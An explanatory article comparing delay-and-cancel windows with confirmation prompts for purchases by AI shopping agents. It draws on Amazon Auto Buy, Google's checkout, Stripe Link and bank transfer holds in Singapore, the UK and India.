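# Delay-and-cancel windows as an alternative to confirmation prompts for AI agent purchases

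## What is a cancel window, and how does it differ from a confirmation prompt?

An AI shopping agent is a program that looks for goods on a person's behalf and, in newer versions, also pays for them. Some purchases will look unusual, for example because the price is high or the person has never dealt with the shop. A flagged purchase is an unusual purchase that a rule or risk score selects for a check before it becomes final.

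A confirmation prompt asks the person to approve a purchase and holds it until they do. A cancel window is a set period after a notice during which the person can stop the purchase, which goes ahead if they don't respond.

### One order under each check

Suppose Maya asks her agent at 2:00 for a pair of hiking boots. The agent finds some for $180 at a shop she has never used, and a rule flags the order.

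Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, uses a confirmation prompt. The person must approve every agent purchase with a passkey, a fingerprint or a face scan. At 2:00, Maya's agent files a spend request with the amount, the shop and a description of the purchase. Stripe's developer instructions, *Enable agents to spend*, require the description to be at least 100 characters long. Her phone buzzes, and the agent checks every couple of seconds for an answer. If she approves at 2:05, Link gives the agent a one-time card number and the agent can check out immediately. If she declines, the purchase doesn't go ahead. If she is on a plane, the request expires unanswered at 2:30, with no purchase and no charge. She can ask the agent to try again after landing, but her size may have sold out by then.

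Link's FAQ lists 30 minutes to respond in one answer and ten in another. Stripe's command-line tool for agents also stops checking for an answer after ten minutes by default, which Stripe notes is shorter than the approval window. The agent could therefore miss a yes from Maya at 2:15, unless the developer has changed the setting or the agent checks again later.

With a 30-minute cancel window on the same order, Maya gets a notice at 2:00 with the price, the shop and the deadline for cancelling. The agent will place the order at 2:30 unless she cancels. If she cancels at 2:05, the agent doesn't order the boots, just as if she had declined a prompt. If she looks at 2:05 and is happy with the order, she does nothing, and the agent places it at 2:30, 25 minutes later than with the prompt. If she is on the plane, the agent still places the order at 2:30.

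As long as Maya sees the message and acts on it, the two checks differ only in speed, and the prompt is faster for a purchase she wants. The main difference between the designs is the silence default, which is what the system does when she doesn't respond. If she misses a prompt, a purchase she wanted doesn't go through, while if she misses a cancellation notice, one she didn't want does, and she may have to return some boots or, if the shop is a front for fraud, lose $180.

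A confirmation prompt can have a much longer deadline than Link's and still default to no purchase. Under Ask to Buy, which lets a parent vet a child's downloads, a request expires if the parent doesn't approve it within 24 hours, and the child must make it again, according to Apple's *Approve what your child can purchase and download with Ask to Buy*.

Engineers made this distinction well before AI agents could shop. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7, it acts first and then informs the human. A message that reaches Maya after the money has gone belongs at level 7, even if it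 looks like a cancel window on her phone.

Researchers on cockpit automation call the two defaults management by consent and management by exception. In *Automation Management Strategies*, Olson and Sarter (2000) surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, most often because they wanted control. But the pilots leaned towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task mattered little. These are stated preferences, so the survey doesn't show which arrangement catches more errors. Still, much household shopping is a low-stakes task done in the middle of a busy day, and someone who answers prompts all day may start approving requests without reading them, a tendency known as approval fatigue.

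### When a payment becomes final

How long a purchase can be stopped depends partly on how the payment is processed. A card payment starts with authorisation, in which the shopper's bank confirms within seconds that the money or credit is available and reserves it. No money moves at this point, according to Stripe's *Card authorization explained*. It moves after capture, when the merchant's bank requests the reserved sum. Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* estimates that settlement, when the funds reach the merchant, typically takes one to three business days.

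The reservation lapses if the merchant doesn't capture the money before the authorisation expires. Most authorisations expire in five to ten days, and Shopify's *Payment authorization and capture* lists a limit of seven days for shops that use the company's own payment service.

Finality is the point after which nobody can reverse a payment without the recipient's cooperation or a dispute. For a card purchase, capture is a good enough marker of finality, because until then the funds are only reserved and the reservation can be released. An instant bank transfer can become final within seconds of being sent, so any cancel window has to come before the transfer is sent.

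### What waits during the window

A cancel window needs something to actually wait while the clock runs, and designs differ in what that is.

The simplest design holds the order and sends nothing to the shop or the bank until the time is up. Many people already know this from email. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* explains that Gmail shows an "Undo" button after the user hits send, for five seconds by default and for up to 30 if the user changes a setting. Gmail only delays sending and can't recall a message that has left. If the user does nothing, the message goes, as the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains. Five seconds is enough to catch a slip that the sender spots at once, such as a missing attachment, but the sender has to be at the screen, and Maya may be nowhere near hers when the agent decides to buy.

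The delay has to be longer for agents. WAIaaS, a program that sits between an AI agent and a cryptocurrency wallet, sorts transactions into four tiers by dollar value. In the sample settings in Wallet Guy's *4-Tier Security Model*, payments up to $100 go out immediately, and those up to $500 do too, but with a notification. Payments up to $2,000 wait in a queue for 15 minutes, during which the owner can cancel them. Anything larger waits until the owner approves it with a cryptographic signature. WAIaaS thus uses a cancel window for payments in the third tier and a confirmation prompt for those in the fourth.

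In a second design, the payer's bank provisionally debits the account but doesn't deliver the funds until the window closes. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes this for transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more to individuals and small firms. The payer would have one hour after the debit to cancel for any reason.

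Unlike the Indian proposal, which would impose a delay, a US rule lets people cancel remittances, which are transfers sent abroad, without requiring the provider to hold the money. *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*, from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, gives the sender 30 minutes after payment to cancel. The provider must then refund everything, including fees, within three business days. But the right ends early if the recipient has already picked up the money or has it in an account, so if a transfer arrives in four minutes, the sender has only those four minutes to cancel.

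In a third design, the agent places the order at once and the person can cancel until the shop dispatches the goods. Amazon's automatic buying works roughly this way. Card payments suit this design because a merchant can authorise the payment when the customer orders and capture it when the item ships. Priority Commerce's *Authorize Now, Capture Later* describes pre-orders in these terms. If the customer cancels in between, the merchant voids the authorisation and the bank releases the money. But Stripe notes that many systems capture the payment automatically after authorisation. With such a merchant, Maya could cancel her boots before they ship and still have to wait for a refund. Even an authorisation hold can stay on the customer's statement for up to 30 days, according to Shopify.

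Each design also needs a different party to act on the cancellation. The agent's own software can drop an instruction it hasn't sent, but the bank has to stop a provisional debit, and the shop has to cancel an order it has already received. *TrustBound* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, gives an example in which stopping the agent may not stop the payment. A travel business's agent requests a $200 hotel payment, no reply comes back in time, and the business pauses the agent for review. Pausing stops new requests, but the old one may still be in the payment provider's queue and complete minutes later, or it may have already completed and only the reply was lost. Similarly, if Maya's cancel button reached only the agent, she could believe she had cancelled a purchase that still went through.

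### Refunds and chargebacks come later

Once a payment is final, the customer can still seek a refund, in which the merchant agrees to return the money, or a chargeback, in which the customer disputes the payment and the card system takes the money back from the merchant's side. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* predicts that customers will turn to both when an agent books the wrong hotel or orders the wrong bag, with costs for card issuers and merchants. Both remedies determine who pays for a mistaken purchase, often after the parcel has arrived, but neither prevents it. The Reserve Bank of India also observes that payment networks typically offer chargebacks for payments to merchants, while transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard.

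In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify the actions of AI agents by how far someone can reverse them, and they set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. An order that never left Maya's side of the system meets all three. Once the shop has the order, she needs the shop's help to undo it, and the shop has her address. A refund is at best what they class as compensation, where the person accepts some remaining difference from the starting point, such as the cost of return postage. They also warn that a nominal refund doesn't by itself show that every consequence is bounded. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more checking it deserves beforehand.

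### What the designer has to decide

The instruction to "add a cancel window" therefore leaves at least six choices open, and existing systems make them quite differently.

- What triggers the window? An amount is the easiest trigger to write down. The Reserve Bank of India chose ₹10,000 because payments above that line make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so small payments can stay instant at little cost. Amount alone can miss the point, however. Under the sample WAIaaS settings Maya's $180 order would go out immediately with a notification, because the spending tiers take no account of whether she knows the shop.

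- How long does it last? The examples so far run from Gmail's five seconds to the Indian hour. An agent's window has to be long enough for the person to come across the notice in the ordinary course of a day, and short enough that the price and the stock hold. If the merchant is keeping an uncaptured authorisation in the meantime, the life of that authorisation sets a ceiling.

- Who gets the notice, and how? A push notification, an email and a text message reach different people at different speeds. This matters more for a cancel window than for a prompt: if nobody sees a prompt, the purchase stops, but if nobody sees a notice, there has in effect been no check at all. The content matters as well. Stripe's description of at least 100 characters would serve a notice as well as it serves a prompt, provided that the deadline appears next to it.

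- Who may cancel? It could be the account holder alone, or also a spouse, a carer or the bank. There is a case for making cancellation easier than approval, since a mistaken cancellation usually costs a repeat order while a mistaken approval can cost the whole sum. WAIaaS demands the owner's signature to approve a large payment, and a designer needn't ask for as much from someone who only wants to stop one.

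- May the user skip the wait? Without this option, the attentive Maya of 2:05 waits 25 minutes for nothing. The Indian proposal would let payers exempt a particular urgent transfer, or a payee they trust, from the delay. The Reserve Bank concedes the weakness, which is that a fraudster who can talk a victim into a transfer can probably talk the victim into the exemption too.

- What happens at expiry? By definition the purchase goes ahead, but the system could first check that the price hasn't changed, or ask again if something new looks wrong. In the Indian proposal a bank that finds a transfer unusual may use the hour to seek reconfirmation from the payer, and it carries out the transfer if the payer still wants to proceed. The proposal doesn't settle what the bank does if the payer never replies to that second message. If the bank keeps holding the money, then for the most suspicious transfers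 the cancel window has become a confirmation prompt.

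## Which shopping orders can be cancelled in time, and do shopping agents use this?

Amazon's Auto Buy feature already uses a cancel window for agent purchases. It buys an item once the price falls to a level the customer has chosen, and the customer then has a day to cancel the order. Google's shopping agent takes almost the same instruction but requires the customer's confirmation before it pays.

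### How Auto Buy works

In a press release about its Black Friday sales, Amazon (2025) announced a new automatic buying feature for Rufus, its AI shopping assistant. Suppose Maya wants headphones that cost $100, but thinks that is too much.

1. She opens the headphones' page in the Amazon app and types "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off". She could also name a price, such as $70.
2. Rufus shows her the price details, and she ticks a box labelled "Auto Buy". When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested the feature, the fine print at this point gave users "24 hours to cancel before it ships".
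3. The assistant checks the price every 30 minutes, whether or not she has the app open.
4. When the price reaches $70, the assistant places the order with her default card and delivery address.
5. Amazon sends her a notification. She can cancel free of charge for 24 hours, and if she does nothing, the headphones ship.

Auto Buy requires Prime, Amazon's paid membership, and covers only items that ship from Amazon's own warehouses, according to Volvoikar (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*. A request stays active for six months unless the customer withdraws it. Cobalt_Blue_FF (2026), a user on the bargain forum Slickdeals, lists further limits: one request and one unit per item, 200 active requests per customer, and no coupons. Danny Deal Guru's *Amazon's New Auto Buy Feature Automates Your Orders Based on Target Prices* repeats the one-unit, 200-request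 and coupon limits. These limits come from bargain hunters, not Amazon, so they are less certain than the 24-hour figure.

Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" on May 13, 2026 and kept Auto Buy. A week later, Volvoikar cited Amazon's Auto Buy FAQ for the 24-hour cancellation period. The newest descriptions, in Amazon's guide to the assistant (updated October 29, 2026) and its holiday shopping guide (updated November 9), still include automatic purchases at a target price but don't mention a cancellation period. Both are short promotional guides, so the omission is only weak evidence that the terms have changed. But someone who learns about Auto Buy from the November guide won't learn from it that they have a day to cancel.

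It's also unclear whether Amazon holds the parcel for the full 24 hours. If it does, Maya gives up the same-day delivery that the company offers in more than 9,000 American cities and towns. If Amazon ships the parcel as soon as it is ready, her window could close early and she would have to return the headphones. Amazon's fullest description promises "free 24-hour cancellation", which fits a full-day hold better.

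Whether Maya's silence counts as consent matters less here than it did with the hiking boots, because she picked the headphones herself, named the price and ticked a box. But six months is a long time, and she may not have thought about them since. Modern Retail raises the case of a shopper who put some garden tools on watch, forgot about them and no longer wants them when the price finally drops. The window mainly protects against outdated requests like this.

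It may work worst during big sales, when people need it most. Sales cut many prices at once, so requests that a customer made over several months can all trigger orders on the same morning. If the limit given on the forum is right, a customer with 200 requests for items at $50 each could get $10,000 of orders and 200 notices that morning. Few people will come near that, but even ten notices on Black Friday would compete with many other messages from shops.

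Amazon also runs the window while earning money from the orders, either through its own sales or through fees from independent sellers, so it gains when a customer forgets to cancel. Will Haire, who runs a marketing agency for online sellers, told Modern Retail that using the feature "feels a bit like handing the casino your credit card", though he thought easier checkout would be good for Amazon and its sellers. Amazon says customers save 20% per purchase on average. It doesn't say how many automatic orders they cancel, which would be better evidence on whether the window works, although a low rate could mean either that people are happy with their orders or that they don't read the notices.

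### Agents that ask before they pay

Google's agent can buy some products for shoppers who track their prices on Google. Google says that when the price reaches the target, the shopper gets a notification and an email asking them to confirm the purchase, payment method and address. According to Google's description of the checkout, the agent then checks on the merchant's website that the price matches the amount the shopper authorised, and pays with Google Pay. Vidhya Srinivasan, Google's vice president for ads and commerce, said at the launch, "We'll always ask for your permission first" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The service is available only in the US, in English and with selected merchants.

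If the user doesn't respond to a price drop, Auto Buy goes ahead with the purchase, while Google's tool does not. Suppose the headphones fall to $70 at 3:00 in the morning, go back up at 7:00, and Maya wakes at 7:30. Auto Buy will have placed the order by about 3:30, and she has until the following night to cancel it. With Google's tool, she wakes to a request to confirm the purchase, but the $70 price is no longer available.

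Now suppose Maya's sister gave her the same headphones last month. If Maya ignores Google's request, nothing will be bought. With Auto Buy, a second pair will arrive unless she sees the notice and cancels the order.

The better default therefore depends on how brief the discount is and how likely the shopper is to have changed her mind. Auto Buy's default makes sense for brief discounts, because the price may rise before she answers a confirmation prompt. Amazon could do more to account for changed minds by shortening the six-month period, or by asking again about requests more than a few weeks old and keeping the cancellation window for newer ones.

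Amazon uses confirmation prompts in some other features. Scheduled Actions can add dog food to the cart every month, but the customer has to review the cart and check out. An older Amazon service, Subscribe & Save, ships repeat orders automatically. Volvoikar compares the two and thinks the extra step may be worth it for people who have received things they didn't need. Another feature, Buy for Me, sends an agent to buy from a different shop's website. Modern Retail notes that the shopper still has to approve the purchase, although Amazon describes the feature as handling all of it.

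| Tool | How the purchase happens | If the shopper never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Auto Buy | The assistant orders at the target price | The order ships |
| Amazon Scheduled Actions | The assistant fills the cart and the shopper checks out | The items stay in the cart |
| Amazon Buy for Me | The shopper approves and Amazon buys from another shop | No purchase |
| Google's agentic checkout | The shopper confirms and the agent buys from the merchant | No purchase |
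| ChatGPT, since March 2026 | The shopper uses the merchant's own checkout | No purchase |

So Amazon treats a customer's silence as approval only where it also runs the warehouse. It hasn't given this as the reason, but it would be a sensible one, because Amazon can stop a parcel in its own warehouse but would have to ask another shop to stop a Buy for Me order. Google's agent would have to ask the shop to cancel every time, whatever it buys.

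OpenAI has moved away from taking payments. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people find and pay for products inside a ChatGPT conversation. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the feature in March 2026 after weak uptake and turned to helping people find and compare products. The Keyword quotes OpenAI as saying that the first version lacked the flexibility it wanted and that merchants would use their own checkouts instead. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*, those checkouts will be either in the merchants' apps within ChatGPT or on their websites. Any cancel window is therefore up to the merchant.

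### Can a payment protocol carry a cancellation period?

An agent that buys from many shops would benefit from a standard way to tell each shop that an order can still be cancelled. Google helped develop the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets agents, shops and payment companies work together. Google says it covers everything from finding a product to support after the purchase. UCP is compatible with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which handles the payment.

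When Google announced AP2 in September 2025, it described digitally signed instructions called mandates. A shopper who won't be present for a purchase can sign one in advance, setting price limits, timing and other conditions. That suits an instruction like Maya's for the headphones, but the timing condition only limits when the agent may buy and doesn't give her a period in which to cancel. For that, the order would have to give the shop a deadline, and both sides would have to agree that the shop will accept any cancellation before the deadline and won't dispatch the goods until then. A shop that receives only proof that Maya authorised the purchase has no reason to delay dispatch.

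An agent can avoid the problem by not sending the order to the shop until the window closes. This requires no protocol support, because the shop receives an ordinary order half an hour later. But the shop hasn't reserved the item or promised the price during that half hour.

Google's newer tools don't seem to need a cancellation window, because a person still presses the button to buy. *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*, Google's 2026 account of its shopping plans, describes a cart that works across retailers. Shoppers either pay with Google Pay "in just a few taps" or move the items to the merchant's site.

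### How a shop can build its own window

A shop can offer a cancel window between authorising a payment and capturing it, as merchants do with pre-orders. It sets the item aside and dispatches it only when the window closes. If the customer cancels, the item goes back on sale and no refund is needed.

Amazon offers a simple cancellation window for orders that independent sellers ship themselves. *You can now set a window to auto-approve buyer cancellation requests* explains that sellers can choose a period, such as two hours, during which Amazon automatically approves buyers' cancellations. After that, the seller decides whether to approve a request. Once the seller confirms shipment, the buyer can no longer cancel. Cancellations by buyers don't count against the seller's cancellation rate, which Amazon tracks.

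One seller who replied to the announcement liked having less manual work and chose the maximum window, 72 hours. Others complained that they couldn't set the window below 30 minutes or switch it off. These are only a few forum comments, but they give a good idea of the drawbacks of a window for shops.

One drawback of a cancellation window is that it ties up stock. The number of items set aside at any moment is roughly the number of orders per hour multiplied by the window's length in hours. A shop that sells 20 pairs of boots a day and holds each order for 24 hours has about 20 pairs set aside. With a 30-minute window, the average is less than half a pair.

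Setting those boots aside can lose the shop money only when a customer cancels, because the other pairs already have a buyer. If customers cancel one order in ten, about two pairs a day are off sale for up to 24 hours, which matters only if another customer would have bought them in that time. It matters more if the pairs don't go back on sale properly. One seller in the Amazon discussion wrote that cancelled items quite often fail to return to the inventory count, so someone has to check.

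Authorisations also expire. A one-day window takes up little of the seven days that Shopify allows shops using its own payment service, but expiry can be a problem for goods made to order. Suppose a bootmaker gives customers two days to cancel, then takes six days to make the boots, and captures the payment at dispatch. The capture then falls on day eight, a day after the authorisation has lapsed. The bootmaker has to request a new one, and if the bank declines it, they have made boots in the customer's size without being paid. They could avoid this by capturing the payment when the two days are up and work begins.

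The effect of a cancellation window on dispatch depends on the time of day. An order that arrives at 9 p.m. at a warehouse that opens at 8 a.m. can have an 11-hour window without being delayed, since nobody would have touched it before then. But one seller of customised products in the Amazon discussion starts work as soon as an order comes in and has a 2 p.m. cut-off for same-day handling. A 30-minute window would push an order placed at 1:45 p.m. past the cut-off and could delay it by a day.

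Another seller asked whether the window could stay open until the shop buys the postage label or confirms shipment. This seems better than a fixed number of minutes because it gives each customer as long as the shop's schedule allows. But the shop then can't promise a deadline, and a notice that says "you can cancel until we pack it" is less useful to Maya than "you can cancel until 2:30".

### When a cancelled order ships anyway

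Many shops manage their Amazon orders in separate software. One seller estimated that an order takes five to 15 minutes to reach the software, and that shipping information takes another five to 15 to get back to Amazon. During those 10 to 30 minutes, a buyer can cancel an order that the warehouse is already packing. Amazon then shows the order as cancelled, but the parcel still arrives, and the customer, in the seller's words, "gets a free product". The seller had recently caught an automatically cancelled order before it shipped.

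The shop would bear the loss here, but Maya would bear it if her cancellation reached only the agent. In either case, a cancel command doesn't guarantee recovery once the warehouse may have acted on the order, as Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration imply.

The shop should start packing only after the window has closed and any software lag has passed, so a 30-minute window with a possible 15-minute lag means waiting 45 minutes. The agent should wait for the shop to confirm the cancellation before telling Maya that the order is cancelled. Until then, "cancellation requested" would be more accurate.

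### Which purchases leave room for a window

An agent can give the user time to cancel by holding the order back, or by placing it immediately and relying on the shop's cancellation terms. Holding the order back works with any shop, but the item may sell out or its price may rise. Ordering immediately secures the item and the price, but the user can back out only if the seller accepts the cancellation. The better choice depends on what the user is buying.

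Ordinary shipped goods suit either kind. The shop usually needs some hours to pack and dispatch them, and there are plenty of other pairs of the same boots. If Maya misses the window, she can still return most things, though Tom's Guide's *What to Do About Accidental Amazon Orders* warns that Amazon sometimes charges a return fee. Some buyers also have a legal right to withdraw from an online sale.

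Refundable bookings are even better suited to a window after the order. If a hotel allows free cancellation until two days before arrival, the agent can book the room at once and Maya may have weeks to change her mind. The agent doesn't have to build anything, but it must remember the hotel's deadline and remind her shortly before it, because a notice she saw in March won't help much with a deadline in June. If the agent has also booked a train for the trip, cancelling the room still leaves her with the train ticket.

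With a non-refundable ticket, the cancel window has to come before the purchase. Waiting half an hour probably changes nothing for a seat on a half-empty train, but if a concert sells out in ten minutes, a 30-minute window means that Maya doesn't get a ticket. A confirmation prompt works better for the concert if she has her phone in her hand, since she can say yes within a minute. A cancel window could be just as fast if it included a "buy now" button. If she is asleep, the agent can only get the ticket by buying it without either check. She would have to decide in advance whether to allow that, ideally with a maximum price.

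If stock is limited but the seller accepts cancellations, the agent should order first and let Maya cancel later, as Auto Buy does. But if thousands of agents reserve the last few pairs of a popular shoe while their owners decide, other customers will see "sold out" for shoes that later come back on sale. Shops might respond by shortening their cancellation windows or charging for cancellations.

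When a cancel window comes before the order, the agent should check the price again at the end of the window. If Maya doesn't cancel a $180 pair of boots, that shouldn't count as agreeing to buy them at $240. Google says that when its agent is buying an item, the purchase fails and the shopper gets a message if the item goes out of stock or its price changes significantly after the shopper confirms. An agent with a cancel window could do the same when the window ends, and ask again if the price has gone up. If the price has dropped, it can buy the boots without asking.

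For digital goods, the window can depend on use as well as time. Tom's Guide reports that Amazon refunds an accidental video purchase within 24 hours if the customer hasn't started watching. For Kindle books the limit is seven days. These terms work for people, who often buy a film hours before watching it, but an agent may use what it buys within seconds. If Maya asks for a summary of a market report that costs $90, the agent could buy the report, read it and write the summary before she has looked at the notice. By then the seller has good reason to refuse a refund, since she already has what she paid for. If the seller refunds unopened files, the agent could buy the report and leave it unread until the window closes. Otherwise it has to wait before buying, which usually only delays the summary, since a digital file rarely sells out.

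## How do banks delay suspicious transfers, and do the delays reduce fraud?

Bank holds mostly target authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster deceives the victim into sending the transfer. A confirmation prompt does little to stop these scams, because the victim still believes the fraudster's story and will confirm the payment. A delay gives the victim time to realise that the story is false. The Reserve Bank of India says that account takeover fraud is now negligible in India and that most cases are authorised push payment scams.

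Banks in Singapore and the UK delay some transfers. India proposed a delay in April 2026 and left it out of its draft rules in November. The official figures are either forecasts or date from before the delays began, so they don't show whether delays reduce fraud.

### Singapore: a day's wait before an account empties

Since 15 October 2025, seven large retail banks in Singapore have held or rejected transfers that would quickly drain an account. The rule, described in the Association of Banks in Singapore's press release *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), covers current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer would bring the total sent within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank either holds the transfer for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank also holds or rejects all later transfers from the account.

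Suppose Mr Tan has S$60,000 in savings, and a caller posing as a police officer persuades him to move it to a "safe" account. At 9:00 he sends S$20,000, a third of the balance, and it goes through. At noon he tries to send another S$15,000. That would bring the total to S$35,000, or 58% of his original balance, so the rule applies.

If his bank holds the S$15,000 transfer, it tells him immediately in its app or on its website and explains how to cancel. If he cancels, the money stays in his account. Otherwise, the bank releases it at noon the next day. This cancel window doesn't protect the first S$20,000, which has already been sent.

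If his bank rejects the transfer instead, the money stays in his account unless he verifies the payment with the bank and sends it again. The rule allows either response, so if two customers in Mr Tan's position both did nothing, one payment could go through while the other did not.

A customer who urgently needs a held transfer can ask for early release, but must verify the request at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. Cancelling can be as simple as using the app. It seems right to make release harder than cancellation, because a scam victim in a hurry then has to take an extra step before the money leaves, and staff at a branch or on the phone may recognise the scam from the customer's story.

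The rule adds up a day's transfers, so a fraudster can't get round it by splitting one large payment into ten small ones that day. Spreading the payments over several days might work. From an account with S$100,000, a victim could send S$49,000 on Monday and S$25,000 of the remaining S$51,000 on Wednesday without moving more than half the balance on either day. The banks also look at other risk factors, so they might still stop those payments. The rule doesn't cover accounts with less than S$50,000, although their owners may be less able to afford a loss.

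The rule applies to a genuine deposit on a flat as well as to transfers like Mr Tan's. ABS told customers to expect delays to legitimate payments and to plan urgent ones, such as share purchases, in advance. To limit the disruption, it exempted recurring payments and bill payments to organisations that the bank recognises as billers.

Singapore's banks also impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device, according to the Reserve Bank of India. The delay helps most against a thief with a stolen login, because it gives the real owner time to notice.

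### The UK: up to four business days, if the bank suspects fraud

Under *Payment transactions to a payment account*, the UK's general rule on payment times, a bank must normally get a transfer to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) created an exception from 30 October 2024, which lets a bank take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment.

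For an order that the bank receives on a Thursday, the exception works like this:

1. The bank has until the end of Friday to establish its grounds for suspicion. After that it can no longer use the exception.
2. Also by the end of Friday, it has to tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do.
3. It uses the time to contact the payer or others who may know more, such as the police or the recipient's bank.
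4. The delay can last only as long as these enquiries need, and it must stop at the end of the following Wednesday, the fourth business day after the order.

Some summaries, including the one in the Indian discussion paper, give the limit as 72 hours. The figure probably comes from a Treasury memorandum, carried by Better Regulation, which says banks may add "up to a further 72 hours" to the usual deadline. The regulations set the limit in business days from receipt of the order, so a hold that spans a weekend can last almost a week.

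The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, explains the test in more detail in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Reasonable grounds need a factual basis and must amount to more than speculation, though the bank needn't be certain. Even people with steady habits sometimes make unusual payments, so an unusual payment is a reason to look further but isn't necessarily suspicious. By that standard, a bank couldn't justify holding Maya's payment just because she had never used the shop before, although that might flag an agent purchase.

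The British hold differs from a cancel window because the regulations don't fix what happens if the payer never responds, so the bank has to decide. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they still suspected fraud after four days but hadn't confirmed it. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the existing rules on when a bank may refuse a payment. Once a bank has established that the payment should go ahead, it has to send it, even if that happens on the first day.

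The bank also bears some of the cost of a false alarm. It must cover any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay, whether or not the payment goes through. If the hold makes Maya late with her credit card bill, the bank owes her the late fee, but it doesn't have to compensate her for missing the chance to buy a share before its price rises.

### India: an hour to cancel

The case for a delay in India began with a steep rise in reported fraud. The Reserve Bank of India gives these figures from the national cybercrime portal. The average loss is calculated from the other two columns.

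| Year | Reported digital payment frauds | Amount (₹ billion) | Average per case (₹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | 5.5 | 21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | 22.9 | 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1,310,000 | 74.7 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 2,400,000 | 228.5 | 95,000 |
| 2025 | 2,800,000 | 229.3 | 82,000 |

The amount grew about 40-fold in four years, but nearly all of that growth came before 2025. If India had introduced a delay at the start of 2025, the delay would have appeared to cause the levelling off.

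The April paper argued for a one-hour cancel window on transfers of ₹10,000 or more mainly because a pause could break a fraudster's hold on the victim. Fraudsters create urgency and keep up the pressure so that the victim has no chance to think. For this reason, the paper favoured a delay at the payer's bank, before the money leaves. It also considered a delay at the recipient's bank, which could still help if the first delay failed or the victim skipped it, but suggested using only the payer's bank to keep the system simple.

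The paper's reasoning for choosing one hour is weaker. It cites the "golden hour", the period just after a fraudulent payment when there is the best chance of stopping the money from disappearing. But that period depends on how fast criminals move money once they have it. The success of a hold at the payer's bank depends on how long the victim goes on believing the fraudster, which could be ten minutes or several months.

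Payments to merchants would have been exempt, whether by card, online banking or the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system. The reasoning was that banks and payment companies vet merchants before they can take payments, and chargebacks are usually available. Recurring payments and cheques would also have been exempt.

Payers could have skipped the wait for a single urgent transfer or for any recipient on a trusted list, and the Reserve Bank recognised that fraudsters could exploit these exemptions. The list seems more dangerous, because a victim who adds a fraudster's account to it loses the delay on every later payment to that account. Singapore's version, which requires the customer to contact the bank, is slower but probably safer.

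The paper also listed more practical drawbacks. Banks would have to build systems to queue and cancel payments, a wait conflicts with the purpose of instant payments, and customers might not understand why some transfers took an hour while others arrived immediately.

### India's second plan: ask somebody else

On 23 November 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft rules that drop the mandatory one-hour delay, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The draft would let customers name a trusted person who must approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses.

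According to IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026), a news agency report that quotes the draft, the bank would send the trusted person a notice with the amount, the recipient's name, account number and mobile number, and any note the customer typed. The trusted person would have an hour to respond. If they refused or didn't reply, the bank would reject the transfer.

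The November plan reverses what happens when nobody responds. Suppose Asha, who is 74, has named her son Ravi as her trusted person, and a fraudster persuades her to send ₹300,000. Under the April plan, she would have had an hour to cancel, perhaps with the fraudster still on the phone, and the money would have gone through if she did nothing. Under the November plan, the money goes through only if Ravi approves it. If he is asleep, the transfer fails, which stops the fraud but would also block money Asha was sending to a cousin in an emergency.

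| Design | Whose answer counts | If they never respond |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, held transfer | The customer's | The payment goes ahead after 24 hours |
| Singapore, rejected transfer | The customer's | No payment |
| UK hold | The bank's, after enquiries | The bank decides whether to pay or refuse |
| India, April 2026 proposal | The customer's | The payment goes ahead after an hour |
| India, November 2026 draft | The trusted person's | No payment after an hour |

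Sending the notice to Ravi instead of Asha may matter more than changing the default, because Ravi hasn't spent the morning listening to the fraudster. A delay only gives Asha a chance to escape the fraudster's influence. When the Reserve Bank first suggested trusted persons in April, it said that someone independent is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the account holder.

But far fewer transfers would be checked. The April version of the trusted-person rule was compulsory for transfers above ₹50,000 by people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities. The November version is voluntary for everyone, so it will miss anyone who doesn't expect to fall for a scam. It also excludes UPI payments, merchant payments and recurring payments. A fraudster who knows that Asha has a trusted person could ask her to pay by UPI instead, up to UPI's limit.

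The April version would also have imposed a 24-hour wait on customers who wanted to change their trusted person and on vulnerable customers who wanted to opt out. So a fraudster couldn't have Asha replace Ravi and then send the money five minutes later. This delay would rarely inconvenience honest users, because people rarely need to change a trusted person in a hurry. Similarly, waiting a day for an increase in an AI agent's spending limit would be a much smaller nuisance than waiting a day for every purchase.

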